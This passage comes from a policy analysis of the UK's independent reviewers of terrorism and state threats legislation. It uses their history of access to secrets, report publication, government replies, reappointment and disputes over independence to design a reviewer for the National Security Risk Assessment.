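Hall preferred the custom-based British system "at least in this jurisdiction", where the role was already "embedded", and he gave his predecessors much of the credit. A risk reviewer would have no predecessors, so the question "Has it come to this?" would carry little weight in the office's first year, when most MPs would not have heard of it.

When Sir Cyril Phillips began the annual terrorism reviews in the 1980s, he had little more to guarantee his access to secret material than Lord Elton's statement in the House of Lords that the reviewer would see all relevant papers. But ministers had to ask Parliament every year to renew the powers he was reviewing, which gave them a good reason to keep the promise. They would not have this reason to keep a similar promise to a reviewer of the NSRA, because it does not need Parliament's renewal.

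Nobody has yet had to build up access as state threats reviewer without the help of the older terrorism post, so the newer post does not prove that custom can carry over to a new office. Parliament created it in 2023 with no right of access, and its first holder, Hall, still produced an annual report. But by then he had spent nearly five years reviewing terrorism law and already had his clearance and contacts. The Home Office advertised the two posts separately in 2026, but the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Welcome to the Independent Reviewer's website* names Rupert Jones as the new holder of both.

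Ministers could put the reviewer's terms of access in writing without passing a law. The Home Office's *Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2026), the advertisement for the newer post, cites a memorandum of understanding as requiring the reviewer to draft all reports at the Home Office. A similar memorandum could list what the Cabinet Office and other departments would show a risk reviewer. This would be quicker than legislation, but a later minister could withdraw the memorandum just as quickly.

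### The Cabinet Office and many departments

The Reviewer's customary access has developed mainly around the Home Office and the police and agencies that work with it. When Anderson was Reviewer, he used his room there about a day a week and valued the chance to talk informally with civil servants. A junior Home Office official arranged his trips and helped him through what he called the "often boggy bureaucratic landscape".

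A risk reviewer would need material from more bodies than the terrorism reviewer does. The Cabinet Office could provide a room and show the reviewer the whole NSRA, including the scores and the spreadsheets that departments had filled in. But the evidence behind a score is often held by the department responsible for the risk, or by the scientists and agencies that advised it. The health department might agree to open its files on pandemics while the Ministry of Defence refused to discuss nuclear attack. Each department would be deciding for the first time whether to give access, and the Cabinet Office might be reluctant to press them on the reviewer's behalf.

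Anderson faced a smaller version of this problem in 2016, when he reviewed the bulk data powers. He wrote personally to the heads of the three intelligence agencies to stress that he needed full disclosure and that it was up to them to prove the powers were useful. They had a strong reason to cooperate, because Parliament was considering a bill that contained those powers. A risk reviewer would write to many more people, most of whom would lose nothing by replying slowly.

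For these reasons a risk reviewer would need a legal right of access more than the existing Reviewer does. Parliament could pass a short provision requiring every department and agency that contributes to the NSRA to give the reviewer any information he or she reasonably asks for. It could also require them to volunteer relevant material, such as a discarded estimate or a paper on a risk that officials decided to leave out, because the reviewer cannot ask for a document without knowing it exists. Prison terms on the Australian model are probably unnecessary, since a court could order a department to comply.

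Hall's objections would still apply to some extent. Ministers might use the legislation to keep the reviewer away from certain risks, and some officials might do only what the law required. But he was defending an arrangement that had worked for decades and that a statute might damage, whereas a new office would have no such arrangement. Informal habits could still grow up around the legal right, as they seem to have done in Australia.

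### Intelligence that allies control

A British statute would be least useful for intelligence from other countries. Under the control principle, the country that supplied the intelligence keeps control over its further disclosure. The second claim that Anderson examined in 2012 concerned this principle. In a case brought by Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo Bay prisoner, British courts had decided that they could disclose American intelligence in open proceedings against American wishes. Ministers said that this had affected the relationship between the two countries' agencies.

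Anderson put the committee's doubts to British agencies and prosecutors and reported their answers. The committee remarked that it was "wholly dependent in this respect on the Independent Reviewer", because it had no way of its own to test the claim. Some campaigners and parliamentarians remained sceptical, so he went to Washington and spoke to senior lawyers and officials at the White House, the State Department, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies. He then told the committee that American agencies were indeed nervous about British courts disclosing their material. After questioning him in detail, the committee accepted this.

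A British summons could not have compelled the Americans to hold those meetings. They agreed to talk, perhaps because they wanted London to hear their concerns. They might be less forthcoming with someone who had come to question an estimate of Russian or Chinese intentions.

In 2012 the Americans were worried about disclosure in open court. A cleared reviewer who reads a report in a locked room and publishes none of it poses a much smaller risk, but an ally might still object to an extra reader. If Parliament had given the reviewer an absolute right to the report, British officials would have to break either the law or their promise to the ally. Parliament would therefore probably make an exception for allied material, and a cautious department could use that exception to withhold a whole file because one paragraph came from an ally. The law could limit this by requiring the department to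 remove only the allied material, hand over the rest and ask the ally for permission to show the reviewer what it had removed.

Hall's preference for trust over compulsion makes most sense for intelligence supplied by allies. British officials can vouch for a reviewer they know, and an ally that has granted one request without trouble may be readier to grant another. Allies will still refuse some requests. The estimate for a nuclear attack may rest heavily on allied intelligence, and a reviewer who had not seen all of it would need to tell Parliament that the check was incomplete, even if they could not name the country that refused.

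## Publishing a report on secret material and getting a reply

The Reviewer sends a draft report to the Home Office, which keeps many of the secret files the Reviewer has read. Officials there check the draft for secrets and factual mistakes and brief ministers. The Home Secretary then lays the report before Parliament, and the government normally replies some time later. The law requires only that the Reviewer send the report and that the Home Secretary lay it before Parliament.

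### The duty to lay and the power to cut

Under section 36 of the Terrorism Act 2006, a Home Secretary who receives a report "must lay a copy of it before Parliament" once satisfied that this "will not prejudice any criminal proceedings". Parliament added that condition in 2012. The section contains no other ground for delay and no power to remove text from the report.

If the Reviewer and the Home Secretary disagreed about a passage, it seems the Home Secretary would therefore still have to lay the report before Parliament. In practice they can settle such disagreements earlier, while the report is in draft. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) described sending in a draft each November for "security and fact checking", with publication meant to follow early the next year. Section 36 does not oblige the Reviewer to accept the changes that officials ask for. But MI5 would probably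 show few more of its files to a Reviewer who insisted on publishing something it considered dangerous.

Section 63 of the National Security Act 2023 explicitly lets the minister remove material from reports on the laws against hostile states if he or she thinks publishing it would be "contrary to the public interest". The minister can also remove material whose publication would harm national security, the fight against crime, the country's economic well-being or the work of the public authorities under review. The minister must consult the reviewer first but does not need the reviewer's agreement. The minister must then lay the rest before Parliament and state whether anything has been removed, but need not say how much or why.

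In 2014 Anderson asked the government to consider statutory rules on removing sensitive passages and on a time limit for laying reports before Parliament. The 2023 Act has rules on removing passages for the newer post, but neither section sets a time limit.

Section 63 is probably the better model for a report on the NSRA, because a risk reviewer would handle secrets from many departments, and some departments would want a formal safeguard. But the public interest ground is too wide, because a minister could use it to remove something merely embarrassing. The economic ground has a clearer use, such as protecting a struggling bank. Parliament could leave out the public interest ground and require ministers to state how many passages they had removed and on which of the remaining grounds.

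On the day of publication, the Home Secretary makes a short written statement, and the government sends copies of the report to the Vote Office, which supplies papers to MPs, and posts it on its website. The Reviewer does not choose the day. According to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Reports* page, departments do not always announce publication in advance, so the Reviewer tries to warn readers on Twitter. The Reviewer has more control over when to submit a report. Anderson submitted *A Question of Trust*, his long report on surveillance powers, the day before the May 2015 general election so that nobody could suggest he had tailored it to the winner.

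### How long publication takes

The government published all of Anderson's early reports within three weeks of receiving them. Anderson explained that security checks, briefings for ministers and printing took up the time. But he once had to remind the government, or its special advisers, that it had promised Parliament it would act promptly.

Hall waited longer than Anderson. He delivered one report at the start of November 2022, and the government laid it before Parliament in early March 2023. He wrote in Counsel that the wait is usually three to four months and frustrates every Reviewer. Hall and Anderson may have measured slightly different intervals, because Hall apparently counted from the delivery of a draft and Anderson may have counted from a more finished text.

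The delays then grew. Hall's next three annual reports on terrorism law came out in November 2024, July 2025 and April 2026. If he delivered each draft in November as usual, publication took about twelve, eight and five months respectively. The 2024 general election and change of government may explain part of the first delay. Hall wrote that he regretted the first two publication dates, and in the next sentence reminded readers of the minister's legal duty.

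Two reports that Hall wrote in 2025 allow a closer comparison. Ministers had asked him to review whether tools from terrorism law would help against hostile states, and they planned to receive that review together with his first annual report on state threats. The review, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation's *Legislation to Address State-Based Security Threats to the United Kingdom* (2025), came out on 19 May. Hall mentioned in it that the Home Office already had the annual report. The government published the annual report on 16 December, almost seven months after the review. Hall described the annual report as much longer, so it probably took longer to check. But ministers also wanted the review as the basis for new legislation, whereas the annual report examined how well and how fairly an existing Act was working.

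Hall saw one advantage in delay. Ministers and police may be readier to accept a recommendation if they have a few months to get used to it before the public sees it. This is plausible, but it does not justify a delay of a year. The argument would also be weaker for the NSRA, because officials now revise it so often that they might have changed several of the disputed scores before the report was published.

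Australian ministers do have a deadline for publishing the Monitor's reports, which Renwick, in his debate with Hall, put at 14 days after delivery. However, the first Monitor submitted his second report in December 2012, and the Prime Minister released it only in May 2013, on the day of the federal budget, when few journalists were likely to read it. Unless the government broke the law, the limit cannot be 14 calendar days. It may count only days on which Parliament sits, and there are few of those in the Australian summer. A deadline for publishing a risk reviewer's report would be safer in calendar days. Three months would probably be enough, even with several departments checking the draft.

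### Replies to the Reviewer

The government must lay the report before Parliament but has no duty to lay a reply, and neither section 36 nor section 63 requires it to write one. A line at the front of Hall's 2026 report records that the government presented it under section 36(5). The Home Office's *Government response to the report of the Independent Reviewer* (2025), its reply on state threats, instead has the words "by Command of His Majesty", which are used for papers that ministers choose to present.

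The government has still answered regularly, usually in a letter from the Home Secretary, but the wait has varied widely. Anderson's 140-page report of June 2012 got a nine-page reply in March 2013. Max Hill, who succeeded him, waited about eight months for the Home Office's *Review of the Operation in 2016 of the Terrorism Acts* (2018). Hall waited almost a year for the Home Office's *Response to the 2021 annual report* (2024). The government published the next reply, Cooper's *Review of the Operation of the Terrorism Acts in 2022* (2024), on the same day as Hall's report.

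| Report | Publication | Government reply |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism Acts in 2011 | June 2012 | March 2013 |
| Terrorism Acts in 2016 | 25 January 2018 | September 2018 |
| Terrorism Acts in 2021 | early March 2023 | 27 February 2024 |
| Terrorism Acts in 2022 | 28 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Terrorism Acts in 2023 | 15 July 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| State threats laws in 2024 | 16 December 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
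| Terrorism Acts in 2024 | 29 April 2026 | apparently none by early December 2026 |

A same-day reply lets readers compare the report and the reply at once, but it may also mean that ministers held the report back until they had decided how to respond. Both reports with same-day replies seem to have waited more than six months for publication.

The government's promises to respond are a poor guide to when a reply will appear. The Home Office's *Report of the Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation* (2025), the written statement to Parliament issued with the state threats report, promised a formal response "in due course", although the response was published the same day. The Home Office's *Report of the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation* (2026), the statement for the April 2026 report, repeated the promise word for word, but more than seven months later no response seems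 to have appeared. Rupert Jones succeeded Hall on 23 November, according to the Home Office's *Reviewer of state threats and terrorism legislation appointed* (2026), and would have to press for a response to a report he did not write.

Departments also differ in how quickly they reply. In his first three years Anderson found that the Treasury, which received his reports on freezing terrorists' assets, always replied within weeks. The Home Office was slower, and in January 2014 the Joint Committee on Human Rights criticised the quality of the Home Office's replies. A risk reviewer would need replies from many departments, and the Cabinet Office would have to collect them.

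The Australian Monitor was less successful in getting a reply. In November 2013 he noted "no apparent response" to any of the 21 recommendations he had made the year before, although the Australian deadline, whatever its exact terms, had got his report published.

### Comply or explain

Neither of the two sections binds the Home Secretary to a comply or explain rule, under which the government must accept each recommendation or give public reasons for refusing it. Recent practice is fairly close to such a rule, though. When she laid the reply to Hall's report on 2023, Mahmood (2025), in *Terrorism Legislation*, told the Commons that she had carefully considered his recommendations. She accepted seven of the ten, accepted two in part and refused one (Mahmood, 2025, *Response to the 2023 annual report*).

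The refusal concerned terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs), the restrictions that replaced control orders in 2011. Mahmood refused to delay issuing new ones until legal aid for the suspect was in place. She argued that their use "must remain responsive to operational needs", and promised an internal review of past legal aid decisions. Critics may find her reason unconvincing, but because she gave one, they can argue with it.

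Some of the acceptances were vaguer. Hall had asked for statistics on new police powers over released terrorist offenders. Mahmood agreed that officials would help the police start collecting the data, but described publication only as "the aspiration". If ministers have to give reasons only for refusals, they can avoid giving any by accepting everything in vague terms. They should therefore also have to state what they will do and by when. Mahmood's letter usefully included updates on recommendations from earlier reports. A vague reply can also hide progress, since Anderson found that officials sometimes did more behind the scenes than they admitted.

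The rule would need some changes for the NSRA. Officials should change an estimate because the evidence has persuaded them, so a duty to accept a reviewer's preferred score would make little sense. They could instead be required to reconsider the score and explain the result. Where their reasons are secret, ministers could announce that they had kept the score and give their reasons privately to the reviewer, who could then say in the next public report whether the explanation was adequate.

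### The unpublished report of September 2014

The hardest case in the Reviewer's history began with an argument inside the Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition government. Between 2005 and 2011, ministers had used control orders to move 23 terrorism suspects to towns up to two or three hours' travel from their homes. The campaign group Liberty called this "internal exile". The courts mostly upheld the moves, and no suspect absconded while relocated. The coalition gave up this power when it replaced control orders with TPIMs. Two men under TPIMs disappeared, one in 2012 and one in 2013. Labour attacked the government over the disappearances, and officials became reluctant to use TPIMs at all.

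On 11 September 2014 the Prime Minister, the Deputy Prime Minister and the Home Secretary asked Anderson to help them resolve the deadlock. They wanted to know whether banning suspects from particular areas was enough, or whether the government needed to regain the power to move them, and if so on what terms. He delivered his report six days later.

Anderson says that in those six days he questioned the Home Office, MI5 and the Metropolitan Police, and listened to officers from regional forces. He read the Home Office's internal reviews of the two disappearances and reread all the High Court's judgments on relocation, including the secret ones. He also reread his notes of meetings with people who had lived under the orders. He concluded that an exclusion zone could not stop a suspect from meeting dangerous associates in his own neighbourhood, and that Parliament should restore relocation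 with legal limits. He also recommended protections for suspects, such as requiring ministers to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that a person had been involved in terrorism before imposing a TPIM.

Officials classified the report so highly that Anderson could not persuade the Home Office to publish even a redacted version as an appendix to his public report on TPIMs the following March. It is his only report as Reviewer that has never appeared in any form. The public report set out his recommendations, so mainly the evidence and reasoning remain secret.

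Some of the secrecy was probably justified, because the report may well have described how MI5 watches suspects and how some of them evade surveillance. But Anderson, who knew what was in the report, still thought it could be sensibly redacted. He regretted the outcome for both the public and the Reviewer, since a Reviewer may need to show that advice was "evidence-based and politically neutral". He had settled a dispute between two parties, and neither side's supporters could check how.

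The report was influential despite the secrecy. Anderson thought his influence had probably never been stronger, and the government was keen to say it had accepted all ten of his recommendations. Even the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which had consistently opposed relocation, reluctantly accepted his judgement. During those weeks he was in effect a confidential adviser whose public reputation helped ministers win an argument.

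Ministers could withhold the report because, it seems, no law obliged them to publish it. The duty in section 36 covers only reports made under that section, and this one was written at the special request of three ministers. Similarly, a government under pressure over its nuclear planning in the NSRA could ask the risk reviewer for a quick private opinion, keep the text secret and tell Parliament that the independent reviewer was satisfied. The duty to lay reports before Parliament should therefore cover everything the reviewer writes for ministers on the NSRA, whoever asked for it. Ministers could still remove dangerous passages, but they would have to lay the rest and admit that they had made cuts.

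### Classified annexes

A classified annex supplements a public report with secret material, and only readers with security clearance receive the annex. It can prevent a repeat of 2014, because the reviewer writes a public version from the start and does not have to persuade a department to release parts of a secret one.

In March 2025 the government published the *Terms of Reference* for Hall's state threats review, which allowed him to add a classified annex if he needed to refer to classified information. The main report was to be published after a "security and fact check review". The terms did not specify who would read an annex, whether the public would know that it existed or whether ministers would have to respond to it.

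Anderson had used a simpler version of the same idea. *A Question of Trust* dealt with some of the state's most secret work, but he sent only one of its 125 recommendations privately, in a letter to the Prime Minister.

An annex may end up holding awkward findings as well as secret ones. Officials who dislike a paragraph can suggest moving it there, which sounds more reasonable than asking the reviewer to delete it. A risk reviewer could resist this by including at least a general version of every conclusion in the public report. If the reviewer explained in the annex why officials had underestimated a particular kind of attack, they could state in the public report that they disagreed with one of the scores for deliberate attacks and had given their reasons in secret. The public report should also list who had received the annex, by office if not by name. Otherwise a minister could later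 deny having known about a warning, and Parliament could not check.

### What a public report on the NSRA could contain

Much of what a risk reviewer would find concerns how officials worked, and the reviewer could usually publish that safely. The Reviewer already publishes similar findings. Hall had attended almost all the meetings since 2019 of the closed government group that considers which organisations to ban as terrorist, and in 2026 he reported that its level of debate and internal challenge had impressed him. He also looked into the only case in 2024 in which police had delayed a suspect's access to a solicitor, and reported that he was satisfied with it.

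A report on the NSRA could begin with the date of the version the reviewer examined and a list of the departments that supplied evidence, noting any that were slow or refused. The reviewer could then state whether officials recorded how they reached each score, told ministers when their outside experts disagreed, and had good reasons for leaving out proposed risks. For the extreme risks, the reviewer could also state whether a likelihood score came mainly from intelligence or from, for example, a discussion among six officials.

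The report could also give numbers. In an invented example, the reviewer examines 40 entries in depth and finds that officials cannot explain the likelihood score in nine. Officials then change four of those scores, successfully defend three and leave two in dispute, with the details of those two in the annex. Parliament would learn far more from these figures than it learns now, and nobody could identify the risks from them.

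Figures for smaller groups of entries would need more care. If the register had only two entries on biological attack and the reviewer reported that officials had raised one of them, a hostile government might learn something from this. A reader could also compare one year's report with the next to work out what had changed. The reviewer could reduce the problem by giving figures only for broad groups, such as all deliberate attacks together.

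The numbers would also be easy to misread. If a reviewer challenged very few scores, the assessment might be good or the reviewer might be timid. Officials might concede trivial points to make the figures look better. The report should therefore count changes that moved a risk into a different band of likelihood or impact separately from minor corrections.

Hall called published statistics "the lifeblood of annual reporting" on terrorism law, and regularly pressed the government for more. A risk reviewer could likewise ask the Cabinet Office to publish how many entries it had added, removed and rescored in each cycle, so that outsiders could follow the assessment between reports.

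The most contentious figure would be the number of NSRA risks with no entry in the public register, which the government has not disclosed. The number alone would probably reveal very little to an enemy, and it would give Parliament its first idea of how much of the assessment the public cannot see. Ministers might still object, and they could remove it under a power like the one in section 63.

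## Trusting one person's word when the evidence is secret

When a reviewer reports that a power is necessary, or that a score in the NSRA rests on good intelligence, readers cannot see the secret evidence, so they have to decide whether to believe the person who has. A jury has a similar problem with the only witness to an accident, but jurors can watch barristers cross-examine that witness. MPs can question a reviewer in public only where the answers would not reveal secret information.

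The value of a reviewer's approval depends on how often he or she would approve something unsound. Suppose an assessment contains 100 sound scores and 100 unsound ones. A strict reviewer approves 90 of the sound scores and 20 of the unsound ones, so about 82 per cent of the approved scores are sound. A lenient reviewer approves 95 of the sound scores and 80 of the unsound ones, so only 54 per cent of the approved scores are sound, barely better than picking at random. The lenient reviewer's objections are still informative, because 20 of the 25 scores he or she rejects are unsound.

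Readers never find out which risk scores were unsound, so they cannot work out how strict a reviewer is. They have to judge from what they can see, such as how the reviewer earns a living, who can reappoint them and whether the reviewer has ever told ministers something unwelcome.

### An outsider with another job

Three strangers recruited Anderson as Reviewer. They got into his chambers by telling his clerks that the Home Office wanted his legal advice, then told him that the Home Secretary, with whom he had no connection, wanted him to take the post. Anderson later called this method of appointment "intriguing, if indefensible". When they approached him, he was acting for an alleged former associate of Osama bin Laden whose assets the British government had insisted on freezing. He gave up the client when he took the job, but having had such a client made it hard for critics to dismiss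 him as a friend of ministers.

He also opposed making the post full-time. He thought the chance to keep practising had attracted strong candidates and best protected a reviewer against pressure. In *To review or monitor terror laws*, published in Counsel, Hall called the Reviewer "a gadfly on the hide of the beast, and beholden to no one". Hall thought arguing cases in court kept a reviewer humble and sceptical. According to his chambers' web page, 6KBW's *Jonathan Hall KC*, he could take some instructions while in office and intended to return to the Bar full time in November 2026.

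An outside career does less to protect a reviewer's independence if the government controls who gets the reviewer's next job. Max Hill left the post in October 2018 to become Director of Public Prosecutions, who heads the Crown Prosecution Service and is appointed by the Attorney General. Nothing suggests that this prospect affected his reports, but barring risk reviewers from government appointments for a year or two after they leave would prevent such doubts about them. The problem could be worse for a scientist than for a barrister, because many scientists depend on public research grants.

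### Colville, Rowe and Carlile

In a March 1994 Guardian article that Anderson quotes, the lawyer Conor Gearty praised an early reviewer, Lord Colville, for a "nagging concern for civil liberties" that had made him "a persistent nuisance to the Executive". Gearty contrasted this with the uncritical approach of John Rowe, who had only recently taken over as reviewer. If Gearty was right, Colville's approval of a power was better evidence than Rowe's, because Colville was more likely to have complained if he had found something wrong. Ministers would have been unwise to ignore an objection from Rowe, because it would have been more surprising than one from Colville.

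Rowe's later conduct does not fit this picture very well, because he went on defending the exclusion power when a minister wanted to drop it. Anderson thought this showed integrity. Rowe may have cared less than Colville about civil liberties, but he was willing to disagree with a minister, and that matters more when readers have to take a reviewer's word. A risk reviewer should be as willing to report that officials have underestimated a threat as that they have exaggerated one.

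A record of being right would help too, but it is hard for a reviewer to build one. Lord Carlile gave qualified support to the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, which the House of Lords, then the highest court, later found incompatible with human rights law. He also backed a plan to let police question suspects for up to 90 days, which Parliament defeated. But he recommended a two-year limit on control orders even though he had read the secret files on the people under them and knew how dangerous some might be. Anderson believed the authorities often listened to Carlile's criticisms because they trusted him. We cannot judge from this whether Carlile read the intelligence correctly, since the judges and MPs who disagreed with him were deciding what the law should allow.

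### Reappointment, vacancies and familiarity

Ministers choose the Reviewer, although the process has become more formal since Anderson was appointed. Since 2013, ministers have picked from a list of suitable candidates drawn up by a panel through an open competition. As Anderson described the rules in 2014, the government alone decided whether to reappoint a Reviewer, who could serve for no more than ten years in total.

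The government has extended Hall's tenure twice. The government notice *Reappointment of Jonathan Hall QC as Independent Reviewer* (2022) gave him three more years from May 2022. Jacques (2024) reports in *Terrorism legislation ‘inadequate’ for those travelling abroad, says Independent Reviewer* that ministers then added another 18 months, to November 2026. Each time, the government was deciding whether to keep someone who was reporting on its conduct. Hall may never have thought about reappointment when writing his reports, but readers can't know that. A single term of about six years, with no reappointment, would remove the doubt with few drawbacks.

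Ministers can also weaken the office by leaving it empty. After Hill left, the government took more than six months to replace him, and the delay drew criticism (Lander, 2019, *New terror watchdog appointed after six-month vacancy*). During the gap, the Home Secretary revoked the British citizenship of Shamima Begum, who had left London as a schoolgirl to join Islamic State. Critics worried that nobody was overseeing such decisions.

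Familiarity with officials is harder to guard against, because a reviewer also needs it. Hall believed that doing the work himself let him build "trusted and unique relationships" with officials and others. Anderson valued the informal talks that came with having a room in the Home Office. Officials will probably be more candid with a reviewer they know and like, but the reviewer may find it harder to criticise them. The legal right of access proposed earlier for a risk reviewer would help a little by making the reviewer less dependent on officials' goodwill.

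Anderson gave a candid example from his own work. In 2013 he and the Joint Committee on Human Rights both recommended changes to the police's power to stop travellers at ports. He was less bold than the committee on how much suspicion the police should need before using the more intrusive parts of the power, and he suggested that this was perhaps because he had spent time watching officers at work. He may have learned something at the ports that the committee had missed, or he may have come to see the matter as the officers did, and he did not seem entirely sure which himself.

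### Searchlight or veil

Anderson subtitled his 2014 lecture "Searchlight or veil?" because he thought independent review could expose how the state uses its powers, but could also shield those powers from other kinds of scrutiny. His example was a 2011 court case about the port power in Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000. At the time, Schedule 7 let police detain travellers for up to nine hours without suspecting them of anything, and made it a crime to refuse to answer questions.

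A man the court called K asked for permission to challenge the power. Mr Justice Collins refused, so K never got a full hearing. The judge noted that the power or its predecessor had existed since 1974, and that Lord Carlile's annual reports had confirmed that it was effective and needed. He did not doubt that K felt unfairly treated, but he held that the power was necessary in a democratic society and that the contrary was "not arguable".

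Carlile's reports were only part of the judge's reasoning, and the judge was sensible to give some weight to someone who had studied the power for years. But K could not examine any secret material Carlile had relied on. A reviewer may also find a power useful without deciding whether the police should be able to use it on people they do not suspect. The judge was probably too confident. By 2013 the European Court of Human Rights had agreed to consider a similar challenge, and in February 2014 the UK Supreme Court gave another traveller permission to appeal.

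Carlile's reports could also help people challenging the government in court. The European Court of Human Rights relied on them extensively in *Gillan and Quinton v UK*, when it ruled against a police power to stop and search people in the street without suspicion. Carlile had already complained that the police were overusing this power. Judges were willing to rely on his reports whether they helped or hurt the government, which made any mistakes in them more serious.

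People rarely go to court over the NSRA, so ministers would be more likely to use a risk reviewer's approval to deflect questions in Parliament. An MP might ask why the government thinks a biological attack so unlikely, and a minister could reply that the independent reviewer has examined the assessment and is satisfied. But the reviewer may have looked closely at floods and cyber attacks that year and only glanced at biological weapons. The reviewer could list in every report the parts of the assessment that he or she had not checked. The reviewer could also, without revealing any secrets, publicly correct any minister who claimed a wider endorsement.

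### The dispute over Hall's independence

Hall's independence was publicly disputed in his last months as Reviewer. On 19 November 2026, four days before his successor took over, the journalist Owen Jones (2026) argued in *The UK's Terror Watchdog Wanted to Ban Palestine Demos*, published on the news site Zeteo UK, that Hall's record "raises serious questions about his independence and impartiality", particularly over Palestine. According to Jones, Hall had called for a ban on pro-Palestinian demonstrations, defended the government's 2025 ban on the protest group Palestine Action, and claimed that human rights groups put up with violence because Gaza had "scrambled" people's brains. Jones added that Zeteo UK had uncovered further details of Hall's dealings with Israeli organisations. Contact with foreign organisations is not improper in itself, and Anderson made fact-finding trips to Israel/Palestine,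 the United States and the Netherlands as Reviewer.

Hall made the "scrambled" remark in July 2026, at the launch in Parliament of a report by the campaign group NGO Monitor on the funding of anti-Israel protests. The report examined Amnesty International and Oxfam, among others. *Leading charities ‘scrambled’ by Gaza warns anti-terror tsar Jonathan Hall* (Prinsley, 2026) quoted him complaining that charities which used to work on civil liberties at home had moved "from debate and research into activism". He then said that people "on the whole" had their brains scrambled by Gaza and tolerated very violent behaviour that they would not have accepted from the extreme right. He was talking about people in general, though he had just criticised the charities. He also warned against "reaching too quickly for sweeping new powers".

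Hall's defenders can point out that he often disagreed with ministers. In March 2025 he criticised the Prime Minister's plan to widen the definition of terrorism, because it might catch people who were "by no stretch of the imagination" terrorists. He had earlier warned against tightening the law on glorifying terrorism. *UK terror watchdog* (Lownie, 2026) mentions both interventions in its account of a festival debate in October 2026, where Hall said he was now "less tolerant of free speech" than many in the audience because hostile states were using that freedom to undermine democracy.

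The courts have so far given some support to Hall's view that the ban on Palestine Action was "novel but acceptable". The High Court quashed the ban, but five Court of Appeal judges overturned that ruling in June 2026 (Metzer, 2026, *Court of Appeal upholds Palestine Action proscription*). The Supreme Court was due to hear a further appeal in late October (Shapiro, 2026, *Palestine Action ban ‘makes a mockery’ of counter-terror laws*). Even a final ruling for the government would show only that the ban was lawful, and people could still reasonably think it unwise.

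Hall's defenders and Owen Jones are partly arguing about different things. Hall's criticisms of ministers are good evidence that he was independent of the government, but they do not rebut the charge that he had taken sides in a political argument about Gaza, since someone independent of the government can still take sides. Readers who thought he had done so would trust him less on related subjects, including the secret evidence behind a ban.

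The dispute may also have affected what evidence he received. Hall said in July that he now barely had "any engagement with these groups" and blamed the charities for withdrawing. Some of them might answer that they had lost confidence in him. Anderson had relied on such groups to point him to people and problems he should know about, and a reviewer who no longer hears from them, for whatever reason, will depend more on officials.

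A risk reviewer would need to speak in public to be heard, but could limit public comments to what the review had covered. If the reviewer campaigned for or against nuclear weapons, many people would doubt the next report on the likelihood of a nuclear attack, however careful it was.

### The appointment of Rupert Jones

When the Home Office announced on 16 November 2026 that Rupert Jones would take over both of Hall's posts a week later, the Home Secretary praised Hall for "rigorous oversight and analysis" that had improved the law. Ministers' praise does not show that a reviewer was soft on them. But the Home Office also credited Hall's recommendation with leading to new powers to designate organisations linked to hostile states. Readers may reasonably wonder how hard a reviewer will look for faults in a power he helped to design, although in this case Jones will review the powers instead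 of Hall.

Rupert Jones is a former judge and barrister whose specialisms included national security and the proceeds of crime. He sat in the Upper Tribunal and was a legal member of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance by the intelligence agencies and other public bodies. He should therefore be used to secret evidence and to ruling on disputes between the state and people who say it has wronged them. Lord Elton specified in 1984 that the reviewer would not be a judge, though a retired judge probably raises fewer difficulties than a serving one.

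The Home Office did not say whether Rupert Jones would keep up any outside practice, which Anderson considered very important. For now, readers have to trust Jones because of his earlier career and the office's reputation. The first risk reviewer's office would have no reputation yet, so readers would have only the reviewer's earlier career to go on.

### One reviewer or a panel

The choice of a single reviewer owed a good deal to parliamentary tactics. According to researchers at the University of Birmingham, Lord Elton offered an annual review in 1984 to head off an amendment that would have written a commission of inquiry into the law. The same year, the government rejected the idea of a review panel on security grounds, presumably because more people would have seen the files.

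Clive Walker, the law professor who later advised Anderson and Hall, revived the idea of a panel in his 2011 book *Terrorism and the Law*. Anderson accepted that a panel could bring more varied approaches and perhaps more authority, but he objected on mostly practical grounds. Members who divided up the work might lose the range and focus of a single reviewer, and a panel would find it hard to maintain the personal relationships the job depends on. Strong candidates might not want to sit on a committee. At worst, the reports would become "the bland products of compromise". He was more open to a panel for an occasional review of the whole of terrorism law.

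Even so, Blackbourn and Walker found in *Independent assessment of the current balance between terrorism laws and civil liberties* that an independent expert added something to the other ways of holding the government to account, and could make counter-terrorism more legitimate. Walker's role as an adviser gave him some stake in the office, so this finding carries slightly less weight than it would from a complete outsider.

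Parliament allowed for a compromise in the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015. Section 46 gave the Home Secretary the power to set up a Privacy and Civil Liberties Board to advise and assist the Reviewer. Ministers have apparently never used that power, and the Reviewer still works largely alone.

Anderson's objections are weaker for the NSRA. One good lawyer can master terrorism law, but nobody is an expert on all of pandemics, nuclear weapons, cyber attacks and solar storms. A single reviewer would have to rely on advisers for much of the science, and readers would have to trust the reviewer's choice of whom to believe. A small panel would also give the public evidence of whether people who have seen the same secrets agree about them, which a single reviewer cannot provide.

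Members could publish their disagreements to avoid bland reports. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did so in January 2014, when three of its five members concluded that the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had no adequate legal basis and the other two published their reasons for disagreeing. Readers could see that people with access to the secrets still disagreed.

The best arrangement for the NSRA is probably one named reviewer who signs the report and answers to Parliament for it. Three or four security-cleared specialists would work alongside the reviewer, with the right to publish a dissent. The reviewer could still build relationships with officials. Vetting the specialists would take time, and more people would see the files, but some outside experts already examine the classified assessments for the Cabinet Office.

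### The removals from the American board

The US board also shows how easily a government can disable a security-cleared body. Its members examine the government's counter-terrorism work and its effects on privacy and civil liberties. On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed Democratic members telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reported that Trump dismissed three members. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, whom Trump had nominated in 2018, sued.

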